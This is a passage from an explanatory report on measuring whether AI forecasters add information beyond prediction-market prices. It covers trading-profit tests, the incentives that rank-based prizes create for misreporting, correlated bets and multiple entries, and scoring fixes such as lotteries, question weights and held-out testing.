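Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also publish a simulated leaderboard in which Claude Opus 4.5 beats the market by 0.0049. The names of real models are only placeholders, so the results are not evidence about those models. They do illustrate that real gains are hard to detect, since three forecasters in the simulation had real information that the price lacked, but after about 350 questions none had a statistically significant gain.

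### Regressing outcomes on the price and the forecast

A regression can estimate how much weight to give a forecast once the price is known. Researchers usually convert probabilities to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fit

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the price + c × log odds of the forecast.

If c is clearly above zero, the forecast contains information that the price lacks. For the 23 superforecasters together, Vaticinus estimated c at 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 1.41. The weight on the price was not distinguishable from zero.

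The weight is a poor score for individual models. On 256 market questions, only 18% of 130 model set-ups had a weight distinguishable from zero. When a model's forecasts closely follow the price, it is also hard to separate their contributions in the regression. Putting the price in the prompt lowered the typical model's weight by 0.19, although its forecasts contained no less independent information than before.

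An entrant could also double the weight c without adding any information by halving the log odds of every forecast, so that 80% becomes 67%. This is a good reason not to award prizes based on c, and I know of no test that does.

### Testing the forecast in combination with the price

A better method is to make one prediction from the price alone and another from the price and the forecast together, then compare their log scores. Vaticinus calls the average improvement the incremental log-likelihood and measures it in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. An improvement of 0.09 nats means the combined prediction typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 9% higher in relative terms, such as 54.5% instead of 50%.

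Suppose a market prices 200 events at 50%, but 100 of them have a 60% chance of happening and the other 100 have a 40% chance. The table compares four forecasters, assuming that exactly 60 events in the first group and 40 in the second happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts for the two halves | Brier score | Added to the price, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 50% and 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Well informed | 60% and 40% | 0.24 | 0.020 |
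| Overconfident | 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 0.020 |
| Reversed | 40% and 60% | 0.28 | 0.020 |

The well-informed forecaster improves the log score by 0.020 nats, from −0.693 to −0.673. The overconfident forecaster adds just as much, because the regression shrinks its forecasts. The forecaster who gets everything backwards also adds the same amount, because the regression gives its forecasts a negative weight. This measure therefore rewards useful information even when the forecasts are very inaccurate, so an organiser should always report it beside the Brier score. Banning negative weights removes the credit for reversed forecasts.

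Small samples also inflate the result. Adding even a useless forecast to a regression improves the regression's fit to the questions used to estimate its weights. With N questions, a useless forecast improves the fit by about 1/(2N) nats per question on average, which is 0.002 for 250 questions but 0.01 for 50. An entrant could therefore raise its uncorrected score by answering fewer questions. To correct for this, an organiser can subtract 1/(2N), or estimate the weights on some questions and measure the improvement on others.

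Entrants who choose their questions can still gain by answering only those where they expect the price to be wrong, so everyone should answer the same set. The organiser should also decide in advance which market price to compare forecasts with, since a forecaster who looks up a newer price will appear to add information to an older one.

### What models and superforecasters add

Vaticinus applied this method to 370,972 resolved forecasts by the models that ForecastBench runs itself. After the small-sample correction, they added an average of 0.0012 nats to the price. The 23 superforecasters in the July 2024 round added 0.091 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.060 to 0.124.

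When the market price is 50%, adding 0.001 nats is like distinguishing events with a 52% chance from events with a 48% chance. Adding 0.09 nats is like distinguishing 71% from 29%.

The models' contribution did not grow as newer ones entered, and the estimated trend was slightly downward, at −0.004 nats a year. This is surprising given how much raw scores improved. One explanation is that newer models mostly got better at working out information already reflected in the market price.

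The human figure is much less certain because it comes from one round and 56 market questions. When Vaticinus compared both groups on those same questions, superforecasters led by 0.087 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177. Some of their lead may also have come from looking up newer prices than the one Vaticinus appears to have used. ForecastBench's own models generally could not look up newer prices.

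The near-zero result for models may not apply to the best AI systems, which search for recent information and combine many forecasts. Systems submitted by outside developers added an average of 0.0040 nats. Vaticinus presents the idea that research helps only as a hypothesis, because the average falls to about zero when these systems' best round is excluded. Some of the systems could also search for newer market prices.

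### A forecaster that trails the market but improves it

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that a system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater contributed more. Ten AI agents each research a question and make a forecast. Another agent then investigates their disagreements, and a final step moves the combined forecast away from 50% to correct for too much caution.

The researchers tested it on 322 prediction markets about politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025 and had at least 5,000 contracts traded. They asked about each market on five dates, giving 1,610 questions. They then looked for the weighted average of forecast and price with the best Brier score, using non-negative weights that add up to one. The table also shows results for 76 market questions from ForecastBench.

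| Questions | AIA Forecaster alone | Market alone | Combined | Weight on AIA Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
| ForecastBench markets | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 |

On the liquid markets, the system's forecasts scored 0.015 worse than the market price (lower scores are better). But a weighted average that gave the system a third of the weight and the market price the rest scored about 0.005 better than the market price alone. Subtracting the system's score from the market's would therefore miss what the system adds.

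The following identity shows why a less accurate forecast can help. If the forecast gets weight w, then

combined Brier score = weighted average of the two scores − w(1 − w) × average squared distance between forecast and price.

A forecaster that copies the market price can't improve on the price when the two are combined. The published scores imply that the AIA Forecaster typically differed from the price by about 20 percentage points. These differences contained enough information to improve the combined forecast, even though the system's own errors were larger than the market's. Random differences would not have helped, because they would have worsened the system's own score by more than combining it with the price could recover.

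The system was given the market price on the ForecastBench questions, and without the price its score worsened from 0.075 to 0.085. Its weight of 0.87 therefore doesn't mean that the price was nearly useless.

Both tests were backtests, so leaked information could have contributed to the improvement. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results revealed later information. On a different set of questions, treating every heavily affected forecast as a 50% guess worsened the score by only 0.0007. Leakage therefore probably doesn't explain the whole improvement of 0.005, but the improvement is so small that even a little leakage matters. The 1,610 questions also provide less evidence than 1,610 separate markets would, because each market appears five times.

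They also ran a small live test in August 2025, in which the system didn't see market prices. On the 64 markets that closed by the end of the month, it scored 0.100 and the market 0.111. The difference was not statistically significant, and the test covered only markets that closed quickly.

These results are compatible with Vaticinus's. The AIA Forecaster does far more research than most of the models in the ForecastBench data, and the two studies cover different markets and dates. An improvement of 0.005 Brier points on even-odds questions corresponds to about 0.01 nats, which is roughly ten times what ForecastBench's models added but well below the estimate for superforecasters. The evidence suggests a good research system can add some information to a liquid market price, while a model that just answers a prompt adds very little.

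### Why accurate forecasts can lose money

Trading profit is an imperfect test of whether a forecaster knows more than the market, because it also depends on how the forecaster bets. Yang and colleagues simulated a simple betting rule in Prophet Arena. The bettor stakes $1 on every market, buying Yes if the forecast probability of Yes divided by the Yes price is greater than the forecast probability of No divided by the No price, and otherwise buying No.

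| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Returned per $1 staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.94 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.91 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.90 |

All three models were better calibrated than the market, but they all lost money. Calibration doesn't show which individual prices are wrong. The betting rule also requires a bet on every market, however little the model disagrees with the price. If Yes and No each cost 52 cents for an even-odds event, a bettor who knows the probability still gets back only 96 cents per dollar bet, on average.

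Trading fees add to the cost. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a backtest for AI traders, gives the fee on the exchange Kalshi as 7% × price × (1 − price) for orders that execute immediately, or 1.75 cents per contract at a price of 50 cents. If the midpoint price is 50 cents but a contract costs 51 cents to buy, buying is worthwhile only if the event's chance is above about 52.75%. The average contribution of ForecastBench's own models was like telling 52% from 48%, which would not cover that cost.

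The AIA Forecaster would also have to bet selectively. If the best combination gives its forecast a third of the weight, a 6-point disagreement with the market justifies moving the price by only 2 points, which is less than a trade costs. The disagreement would have to exceed about 8 points for a bet to be worthwhile. Combining a forecast with the market price can therefore improve accuracy even if betting on every disagreement would lose money.

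Large bets can make a worse forecaster look better. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, the event's true chance is 60%, and traders buy one contract for every percentage point by which their forecast exceeds the price. Ignoring fees, someone who correctly says 60% buys 10 contracts and makes $1 on average. Someone who says 90% buys 40 contracts and makes $4 on average, despite having a worse expected Brier score (0.33 instead of 0.24), but also risks a much larger loss.

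Profits are especially noisy when a forecaster bets on long shots. A $1 stake on a contract priced at 2 cents pays $50 if it wins and nothing if it loses. Even over 100 independent bets of this kind at fair prices, the average profit has a standard error of 70 cents per dollar staked. Winning three of those bets instead of one turns a 50% loss into a 50% profit.

### Trading with real money

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi in early 2026. The models could search the web and traded every 15 to 45 minutes. After 57 days, each model had lost between 16.0% and 30.8%.

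Over the last four weeks, the same models lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket and 22.6% on Kalshi. They could trade any market on Polymarket, but only a fixed list of 29 series of markets on Kalshi. Choosing better markets may explain part of the difference, but the models may also have risked less money on Polymarket. One version of Grok made no trades there, and its return of zero was the best of the six.

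The share of winning bets was also a poor guide. Another version of Grok won 71.4% of its settled Polymarket positions but lost 1.85% of its money. GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% of its positions and lost 0.09% of its money. A trader can win most bets by buying favourites and still lose money by paying too much for them.

The results changed considerably over time. The Grok model that led after the first 34 days was up 15.5% at one point but finished down 20.0%. Zhang and colleagues describe their measure as one that "cannot be gamed or overfitted", but a model can improve its rank by not trading or by taking larger risks. The losses show that these models were poor traders with these prompts and costs, but not how accurate their probabilities were.

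*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better live result, an 80.33% return from a month of trading on Kalshi. Gu, who also worked on Prophet Arena, and colleagues argue that a suitable betting rule can turn accurate forecasts into profit where other rules fail. The reported Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by its variability, was 3.35. If that is an annual figure, as is usual, one month's average return was only about one standard error above zero, so luck could easily explain this promising result.

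Stock trading has the same problem. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a single run covering a year was not enough to tell most of the models apart. Some agents beat a fund that tracks the US stock market, but a simple trend-following rule made more than any agent. The agents also earned as much without news headlines as with them, so their profits were not evidence that they used the news well.

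### Simulated profits and founders' claims

Simulations can overstate profit if they let a trader buy unlimited contracts at the displayed price. Suppose a market offers 100 contracts at 40 cents and the rest at 55 cents, and the event has a 50% chance of happening. A trader can expect to make $10 on the first 100 and lose money on any more. A simulation that buys 10,000 contracts at 40 cents would calculate an expected profit of $1,000.

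FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* reduces this problem by checking how many contracts Kalshi traders are offering at each price. But the company, which sells AI forecasts, places no real trades, so the simulation can't show how other traders would react to its orders. Zhang and colleagues point out that their simulated accounts could always trade, whereas exchanges often reject real orders because nobody will take the other side. In three days of simulated trading on Polymarket, one model made 6.02% and another lost 10.06%, but these results are weak evidence about either model.

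Founders of forecasting companies have made much larger claims. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that one founder claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. The blog's author believes them but provides no audited records.

If every bet were fair, the chance of ever turning $35 into $2 million would be at most about 1 in 57,000, whatever the betting strategy. Luck would therefore be an unlikely explanation if the trader had been chosen in advance, but people usually hear about traders because they have won. According to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*, more than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the 2026 midterm elections. An audit would need to cover all of a company's accounts, deposits, fees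 and open positions, including any strategies it had abandoned.

Even an audited profit might come from speed more than from better judgment. Astral Codex Ten notes that an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mistakes that a person would take hours to find. That speed is valuable to a trader, but it doesn't show that the system would give a client a better probability on a question the client chose. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends reporting probability scores separately from returns and trading costs, because the same probabilities can produce different profits. The founder who reported making $2 million did not expect to do it again, saying that the AI had already taken the easy profits on Kalshi and that similar systems were now competing for the rest.

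## Ranking entries and awarding prizes

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. But if only first place wins a prize, a forecaster may have a better chance of winning by reporting something else. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one question and two forecasters. One thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, and her rival answers 90%. If she answers 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, so by her own estimate she has a 20% chance of winning. Answering 91% raises that to 80%, because she then wins if the event happens, and it worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.012.

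### Betting on a shared cause

Suppose a test has ten questions about next year's policies, and one even-odds election will settle all of them. An honest forecaster answers 50% every time and scores 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler guesses the winner and answers each question 0% or 100% to match, which scores 0 if the guess is right and 1 if it is wrong. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, but the gambler comes first half the time, however many honest rivals there are.

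In a field of ten honest forecasters, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them instead gambles on one of two candidates, that forecaster's chance rises to 50% and everyone else's falls to 5.6%. If a second gambler backs the other candidate, none of the honest forecasters can win.

Extreme answers can help an entrant win here because the questions share a cause. If ten separate even-odds events settled the questions, the gambler would need at least eight correct guesses to beat a score of 0.25, which has about a 5% chance. Answering 51% or 49% would then beat rivals who all honestly answered 50% about 38% of the time, but such small changes barely harm the forecasts.

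The outcomes of real questions usually depend only partly on a shared cause. Paleka and colleagues model this with a hidden fair coin that determines whether a second coin lands heads two thirds or one third of the time. Forecasters predict every flip of the second coin without seeing the hidden one, so the honest forecast is always 50%. The table shows the expected log score per flip, where higher is better.

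| Forecaster | If the coin favours heads | If it favours tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 67% heads | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always 33% heads | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average, but in either case one of the others expects to do better. The honest forecaster also wins less often when there are more flips, taking about 14% of contests with ten flips but only about 4% of those with 100.

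Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and economics in 2025. An honest forecaster would average over both possible winners of the presidential election, but one who wants to top the leaderboard should answer as if one candidate were certain to win.

### Contestants who played to win

Some people have openly forecast this way. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest as saying, "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". The winner also preferred answers that few competitors were likely to give. Witkowski and colleagues describe a contest that the data science site Kaggle ran in 2017 to predict college basketball games. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to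 finish in the top five.

These accounts come from winners, so they don't show how common the practice is or how much it helped. Sempere and Lawsen estimated the benefit with simulations. In a tournament with five questions and 30 rivals, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities and reported them honestly finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting two of the five answers raised this to 17.3%. That was the best of many distortions they tried, and each estimate has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so luck probably makes the benefit look slightly larger than it is.

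They also simulated a contest with ten yes-or-no questions. Five skilled forecasters each took their answer closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100%. Half the time, this improves the average Brier score by about 0.025, and otherwise it worsens it by about 0.075. These five finished in the top five more often than any other group. Equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly did so least often, even less than a group of much less skilled forecasters.

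In a large field, winning is also weak evidence of being the best forecaster, even if everyone is honest. Simulations in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) show that the winner is less likely than intuition suggests to be among the few most accurate forecasters.

Prizes based on rank also discourage people from sharing information. According to Sempere and Lawsen, one top-ten Metaculus forecaster said they commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes.

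### Why more questions may not restore honesty

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that honesty is not always the best strategy, even in a contest with many questions. A forecaster with a clear lead can protect it by submitting forecasts that are more cautious than their real beliefs.

Suppose one forecaster knows that the likelier outcome of every question has a 90% chance and answers 90%, while the rivals know nothing and answer 50%. The informed forecaster loses if more than 30% of the questions end in the less likely outcome. Answering 70% instead raises that limit to 40%. In a contest with 12 questions, the change from 90% to 70% increases the forecaster's chance of winning from 97.4% to 99.6%.

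The incentive to misreport soon becomes trivial as the number of questions grows, though it never quite disappears. With 32 questions, the leader would win 99.9% of the time by answering honestly. Still, anyone who used the misreported forecasts would see a forecast of 70% where the forecaster believed 90%.

Forecasters who are behind have the opposite incentive, since they need something surprising to happen to catch up. Monroe and colleagues expect good forecasters in a close group to exaggerate too, because each has to beat the best of the others. They suggest revealing less of the leaderboard, so that entrants don't know whether they are ahead. That is easy in a contest with a closing date, but the purpose of a permanent leaderboard such as ForecastBench is to show the current ranking.

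### Contests that reward honest forecasts

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always strictly reward honesty if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. They therefore propose a lottery. On a single question, each of n forecasters wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is one minus the Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance, and the organiser adjusts it for accuracy and then draws the winner. With several questions, the organiser averages each forecaster's chances before the draw. A forecaster's chance of winning now rises in a straight line with the score, so honesty is again the best strategy. The forecaster in the opening example would have a 50.5% chance of winning by answering 80% and 49.9% by answering 91%.

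But skill hardly matters in a large field, because nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, where n is the number of entrants. With 173 entrants, that is 1.2%. To fix this, Witkowski and colleagues also propose running a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows. But this version guarantees honest forecasts only if news about one event reveals nothing about the others, so it doesn't solve the election problem.

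*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proposes a lottery that needs far fewer questions to find a good forecaster. In one version, an entrant's chance of winning is proportional to e raised to the power η × total score. A small η keeps forecasts close to honest but makes the draw nearly random. Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, restate the guarantee for independent questions. By their formula, η has to be about 0.0125 to guarantee forecasts within 5 percentage points of entrants' true estimates. An entrant whose Brier score was 0.02 better than a rival's over 300 questions would then be only 8% more likely to win.

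In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no important contest that has used either kind of lottery. One reason is that organisers dislike choosing winners at random. The paper proposes comparing each forecast with the average forecast of the most accurate other entrants instead of with the outcome. Under this method, someone who forecast 6% for an event with a 5% chance would lose almost nothing if it happened. This reduces the role of luck, but the researchers haven't proved that it makes honesty the best strategy. It would also penalise a forecaster who knew more than the rest, and a developer with several strong entries could be compared partly with its own forecasts.

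### The best of many entries

Entering many systems can produce a high score even if every forecast is honest. Suppose ten entries are equally good and their scores differ only through independent luck. Each has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard errors above its true level. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. So in about half of such contests, the best entry scores more than 1.5 standard errors above its true level.

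The table shows the average effect for different numbers of entries. The last column uses the earlier estimate of 0.5 points for the standard error of ForecastBench's best AI entry.

| Equally good entries | Best entry's average luck, in standard errors | In Brier Index points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.3 |
| 273 | 2.85 | 1.4 |

The last row corresponds to ForecastBench's 273 entries. The real effect is smaller than the table shows when entries answer the same questions, because their errors are correlated. If the errors of ten equally good entries had a correlation of 0.8, the top-scoring entry would gain about 0.7 standard errors from luck instead of 1.54.

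The same problem affects FutureEval. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 the top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, a range of 5.7 points. The published margins imply standard errors of about 2.3 points. With independent errors of that size, the scores of ten equally good bots would typically span about 7 points. The order of the top ten is therefore weak evidence of which bot forecasts best. The small range doesn't prove that they were equally good, though, because picking the top ten from 173 bots narrows it.

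Comparing ranks is also misleading if one group has more entrants. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten judged humans and AI to be in "a statistical dead heat", based partly on a contest of about fifty questions in which humans came first and second and an AI came third. The blog acknowledged the role of luck. But the larger group has more chances of a lucky top place, so we can't interpret the ranks without knowing how many humans and AIs entered.

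### Several entries from one developer

A developer gains little by entering ten copies of one system, because they will all do well or badly together. It can gain much more by submitting entries with different predictions. In the election example, two entries that predict different winners guarantee a perfect score for one of them. If three independent elections settle all of a test's questions, eight entries can cover every combination of winners, so one is certain to get a perfect score of 0, while an honest forecaster scores 0.25.

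Sempere and Lawsen describe another trick, in which a forecaster improves its relative score by making bad forecasts from puppet accounts. In a field of 173 bots, an extra bot that gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.1% would add nearly 4 points to every other bot's peer score on that question. The trick would therefore help a developer only on questions that its close rivals had skipped, and only if the puppet's forecast turned out to be wrong.

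Both leading tests accept several entries from one developer. In July 2026, three entries from the company Torchcast led ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, and xAI had more than one entry on the main leaderboard. Two bots with Preseen in their names finished in FutureEval's top five that spring. Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 bots, though these couldn't win prizes. Neither the Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement nor Metaculus's spring analysis mentions a limit on entries per developer.

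ForecastBench also accepts anonymous entries, which its leaderboard hides by default. A developer could enter several systems anonymously and publicise only the top scorer. If it entered three new, equally good systems in every fortnightly round, it would have 78 after a year. If their errors were independent, the top scorer would look about 2.4 standard errors better than it was.

Nobody appears to have shown that AI developers do any of this on purpose. Developers have ordinary reasons to enter several systems, such as comparing two versions. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current AI forecasters make correlated bets, since a model's answers to related questions are often inconsistent. But a developer who keeps last season's best-scoring prompt could accidentally end up with a system that gambles, if that prompt was overconfident about one big event and happened to be right.

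Correlated bets would leave signs in published forecasts. An organiser can group questions linked by the same event, such as an election, and look for an entry whose answers within a group are all extreme and all fit the same outcome. Entries from one developer that agree on most questions but take opposite sides on one such group would be especially suspicious. One example isn't proof, because a forecaster may have good reason to be confident about the event.

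### Changing what the organiser rewards

Spreading prizes over many places reduces the benefit of gambling for first place. Metaculus already does this to some extent. After the autumn 2025 tournament, 29 prize winners replied to its *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, so there were at least 29 winners. But entrants near a cutoff between a prize and no prize, or between a larger and a smaller prize, still have a reason to gamble.

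An organiser could remove the cutoffs by paying everyone a share of the prize money equal to their chance of winning Witkowski and colleagues' single lottery. If FutureEval had divided its $50,000 this way among the 111 bots that Metaculus didn't run, an average bot would have received about $450. A bot with a Brier score 0.02 better than the others' average would have received only $9 more. Developers would have little reason to improve their bots and a strong reason to enter more of them. Sempere and Lawsen warn that prizes which depend too little on accuracy don't reward hard work.

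For an AI company, the publicity from finishing first may be worth more than the prize money, so awarding the money by lottery wouldn't stop it from gambling for a high rank. An organiser could instead publish groups of entries whose scores are statistically indistinguishable, without ranking entries within each group. Organisers and sponsors may dislike this because it would attract less attention.

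The organiser can also limit each developer to one official entry, declared before the round opens, and list the developer's other entries as experiments. If a developer reveals that an anonymous entry is its own, the organiser should reveal all of that developer's other anonymous entries too. These rules take little work, but the organiser would have to check who owns each account.

### Testing again on other questions

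Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecast dates as well as new questions. Suppose a different election settles the questions in each of four periods. A gambler must guess all four correctly to beat an honest forecaster's average score of 0.25 outright, which reduces the chance of success from one in two to one in 16. The organiser has to combine the periods into one ranking, because a separate prize for each would give entrants a reason to gamble every time.

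Metaculus runs a main tournament every four months and a smaller one every two weeks, so it could combine results in this way. But four main tournaments would take 16 months, and developers would probably replace many of their systems before the end. The two-week tournaments would finish sooner, but the results of several might depend on the same election.

To compare bots with professional forecasters, Metaculus uses one set of questions to choose a team of bots and another to score it. In spring 2026, it picked the ten best bots using questions that the professionals hadn't answered. It then compared the median forecasts of the two groups on the questions that both had answered. Luck on the first set gave a bot no advantage on the second, so picking lucky bots didn't bias the result, a 1.25-point lead for the professionals.

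Metaculus also tried other team sizes, and a team of four had the best result. Reporting that team as the benchmark would have reintroduced the selection problem. The method's drawback is that only a third of the 297 questions counted towards the final comparison, which had a margin of error of 3.6 points.

Even when the questions are split into two sets, both sets can still depend on the same event. If one election affects both, a team that guessed its winner benefits twice. The organiser should therefore keep all questions that depend on the same event in one set, or use sets from different periods.

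### Correcting for many comparisons

Metaculus explains the problem of multiple comparisons with 100 fair coins. If someone tosses each coin five times, about three will land heads every time, and it would be a mistake to conclude that those three were biased. Similarly, if thousands of weak bots entered a tournament, some would appear significantly better than the professionals.

The simplest correction divides the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. With 273 entries and an overall risk of 5%, an entry has to be about 3.7 standard errors from the benchmark to count as different, instead of 2. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the test would need about 2.7 times as many questions. Dominus's reanalysis of 527 ForecastBench entries uses a less strict correction.

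Correcting for the number of entries raises the standard of evidence with each one added, so a developer could make it harder for everyone to meet by submitting 100 weak systems. Testing only one official entry from each developer prevents this. Anyone making a claim about that entry should still say how many other systems the developer tried, including any it tested privately on earlier rounds.

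### Giving correlated questions less weight

Frongillo and colleagues point out that a set of perfectly correlated questions provides only as much evidence as a single question. In 2024, Metaculus asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with a certain strain of mpox. Those questions provided more evidence than a single question, because the strain could spread to some countries and not others, but less than 15 independent questions would.

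Metaculus therefore proposed giving each question in a logically related group of N a weight of

log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1).

A group of three questions counts as 1.5 questions, and a group of 64 counts as about six. A question the organiser repeats gets a weight of one half the second time and one third the third time.

The weights substantially changed an interim leaderboard in September 2024. One of Metaculus's own bots rose from 13th to 6th, partly because three related questions about geomagnetic storms, on which it had done badly, now together counted as only 1.5 questions. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th even though it had answered more than 100 questions.

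Weights also reduce the benefit of correlated bets. Suppose a test contains the ten election questions and 20 independent ones. The table shows how much a correct bet on the election improves the overall Brier score, compared with answering 50%.

| Treatment of the election questions | Combined weight | Benefit of a correct bet |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate questions | 10 | 0.083 |
| Metaculus's formula | 3.1 | 0.034 |
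| One question | 1 | 0.012 |

The formula still gives these ten questions too much weight, because one election settles them all. It also can't account for a cause that nobody foresaw, such as a pandemic that affects questions on unrelated topics. Metaculus admits that weights are often a matter of judgement. An organiser should therefore fix the weights when the questions open, as Metaculus planned to do from its next tournament.

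## Testing which measures track forecasting skill

An organiser can test a scoring measure as well as the forecasters. In a simulation, where the organiser knows the correct ranking, the measure should produce a ranking close to that one. On real forecasts, it should rank forecasters similarly on two halves of the questions and in a later period. It should also give no advantage to strategies that take little effort, such as copying a market price.

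### Recovering a known ranking

The Forecasting Research Institute used a simulation to choose ForecastBench's measure. It compared each measure's ranking of forecasters with the correct ranking, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. Dominus quotes the results. The last column, calculated from these correlations, shows how often each measure would put two randomly chosen forecasters in the right order if skill and scores were both roughly normally distributed.

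| Measure | Rank correlation with the correct order | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 | 87% |
| Peer score | 0.81 | 81% |
| Brier skill score (improvement over a reference forecast) | 0.78 | 79% |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 | 73% |

Guessing would get 50% of pairs right. The plain Brier score does worst because it mixes a forecaster's skill with the difficulty of their questions. The simulation supports correcting for difficulty only when forecasters answer different questions, because the plain and adjusted scores rank forecasters in the same order when everyone answers the same ones.

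The adjustment assumes that the market's error on a question reflects how hard forecasters found it. The institute's scenarios included some samples of questions for which the market's error was a relatively good guide to this difficulty and others for which it was a relatively poor one. This is a sensible test, but the figure of 0.91 applies to real forecasters only if the mismatch between market error and difficulty was as large in the simulations as it is in reality. On real questions, the average forecaster's error rises only about two thirds as fast as the market's.

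An organiser's own simulation is limited evidence because the measure and the test can share the same assumptions. If a programmer generates every score by adding a forecaster effect, a question effect and some noise, a method that estimates exactly those effects will recover the ranking almost perfectly, given enough data. But real forecasters may be good at elections and bad at share prices, in which case there is no single correct ranking. Varying the sample of questions also doesn't test whether entrants can deliberately exploit a measure. An outside researcher could test this by adding simulated entrants that copy market prices or skip questions, and reporting how far they rise in the ranking under each measure.

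### Splitting the questions in half

The correct ranking of forecasters is unknown for real forecasts, but a researcher can check whether a measure ranks them consistently. The researcher splits the questions into two random halves, uses the measure to rank the forecasters on each half and correlates the two rankings. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* did this for models on market questions in 25 ForecastBench rounds.

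| Measure | Correlation between halves, 25 rounds | July 2024 round only | Questions needed to match the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.87 | 0.96 | – |
| Regression weight on the forecast | 0.22 | 0.23 | 24 times as many |
| Log-likelihood added to the price | 0.09 | 0.18 | 68 times as many |

The last column uses the Spearman–Brown formula from educational testing. If a test has reliability r, a similar test k times as long has reliability

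kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

To match the reliability of Brier score rankings from 250 resolved market questions, a round would need about 6,000 questions to rank models by regression weight and about 17,000 to rank them by added log-likelihood, far more than any test has.

A low correlation can also mean that the forecasters differ little in skill. ForecastBench's models added almost nothing to the market price, so even an excellent measure would rank them mostly by noise. Added log-likelihood still separated the models as a group from the superforecasters, who added about 0.09 nats. It is therefore a reasonable measure for comparing large groups, though a poor one for ranking individual models.

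The Brier score's high correlation doesn't prove that the score measures skill either. Suppose half the entries in a test copy the market price and the other half copy an older, less accurate estimate. Neither group adds any information, and the order within each group is random. But the price copiers beat the other group on both halves of the questions, which alone produces a rank correlation of 0.75.

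The July 2024 round was similar. The winning version of GPT-4o, which was given the price, added −0.0005 nats to it after the correction for small samples. When the researchers pooled each model's results over all the rounds, the two models with the best Brier scores, Grok-beta and o3, added 0.004 and −0.001 nats. An older model, Llama 3.1 405B, added the most, at 0.013. This is probably too high, since it is the largest of many noisy estimates, but it is still only a seventh of the superforecasters' figure.

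An organiser can reduce the problem by calculating the correlation separately for entries with access to the price and entries without it. The organiser should also put all the questions about one event in the same half, as when choosing bot teams.

### Holding up in a later period

ForecastBench has a 50-day wait for new models because the institute found that it needs about that many days of forecasts to estimate performance reliably, as Bastani and colleagues explain. According to Dominus, the institute found that correlations for rankings on market questions level off at about 0.8 to 0.9. About 70% of the entries in the top quarter stay there, compared with 25% if positions were random. On a leaderboard of 273 entries, about 20 of the 68 in the top quarter would drop out.

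A correlation between an earlier ranking and a later one is weaker evidence of skill if the later ranking includes the earlier questions. If nobody had any skill, scores on the first half of the questions would still correlate at about 0.71 with scores on the whole set, because the whole set includes that first half. A stricter test would compare the ranking after 50 days with a ranking based only on questions that resolved later.

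A test on new questions would be especially useful for checking Cassi's system and the superforecasters. They were the only two forecasters that clearly beat the market price in Dominus's data, before any correction for the number of tests. Ninety entries were not significantly worse than the market, and if none of them had a real advantage, luck alone would make about two look significantly better.

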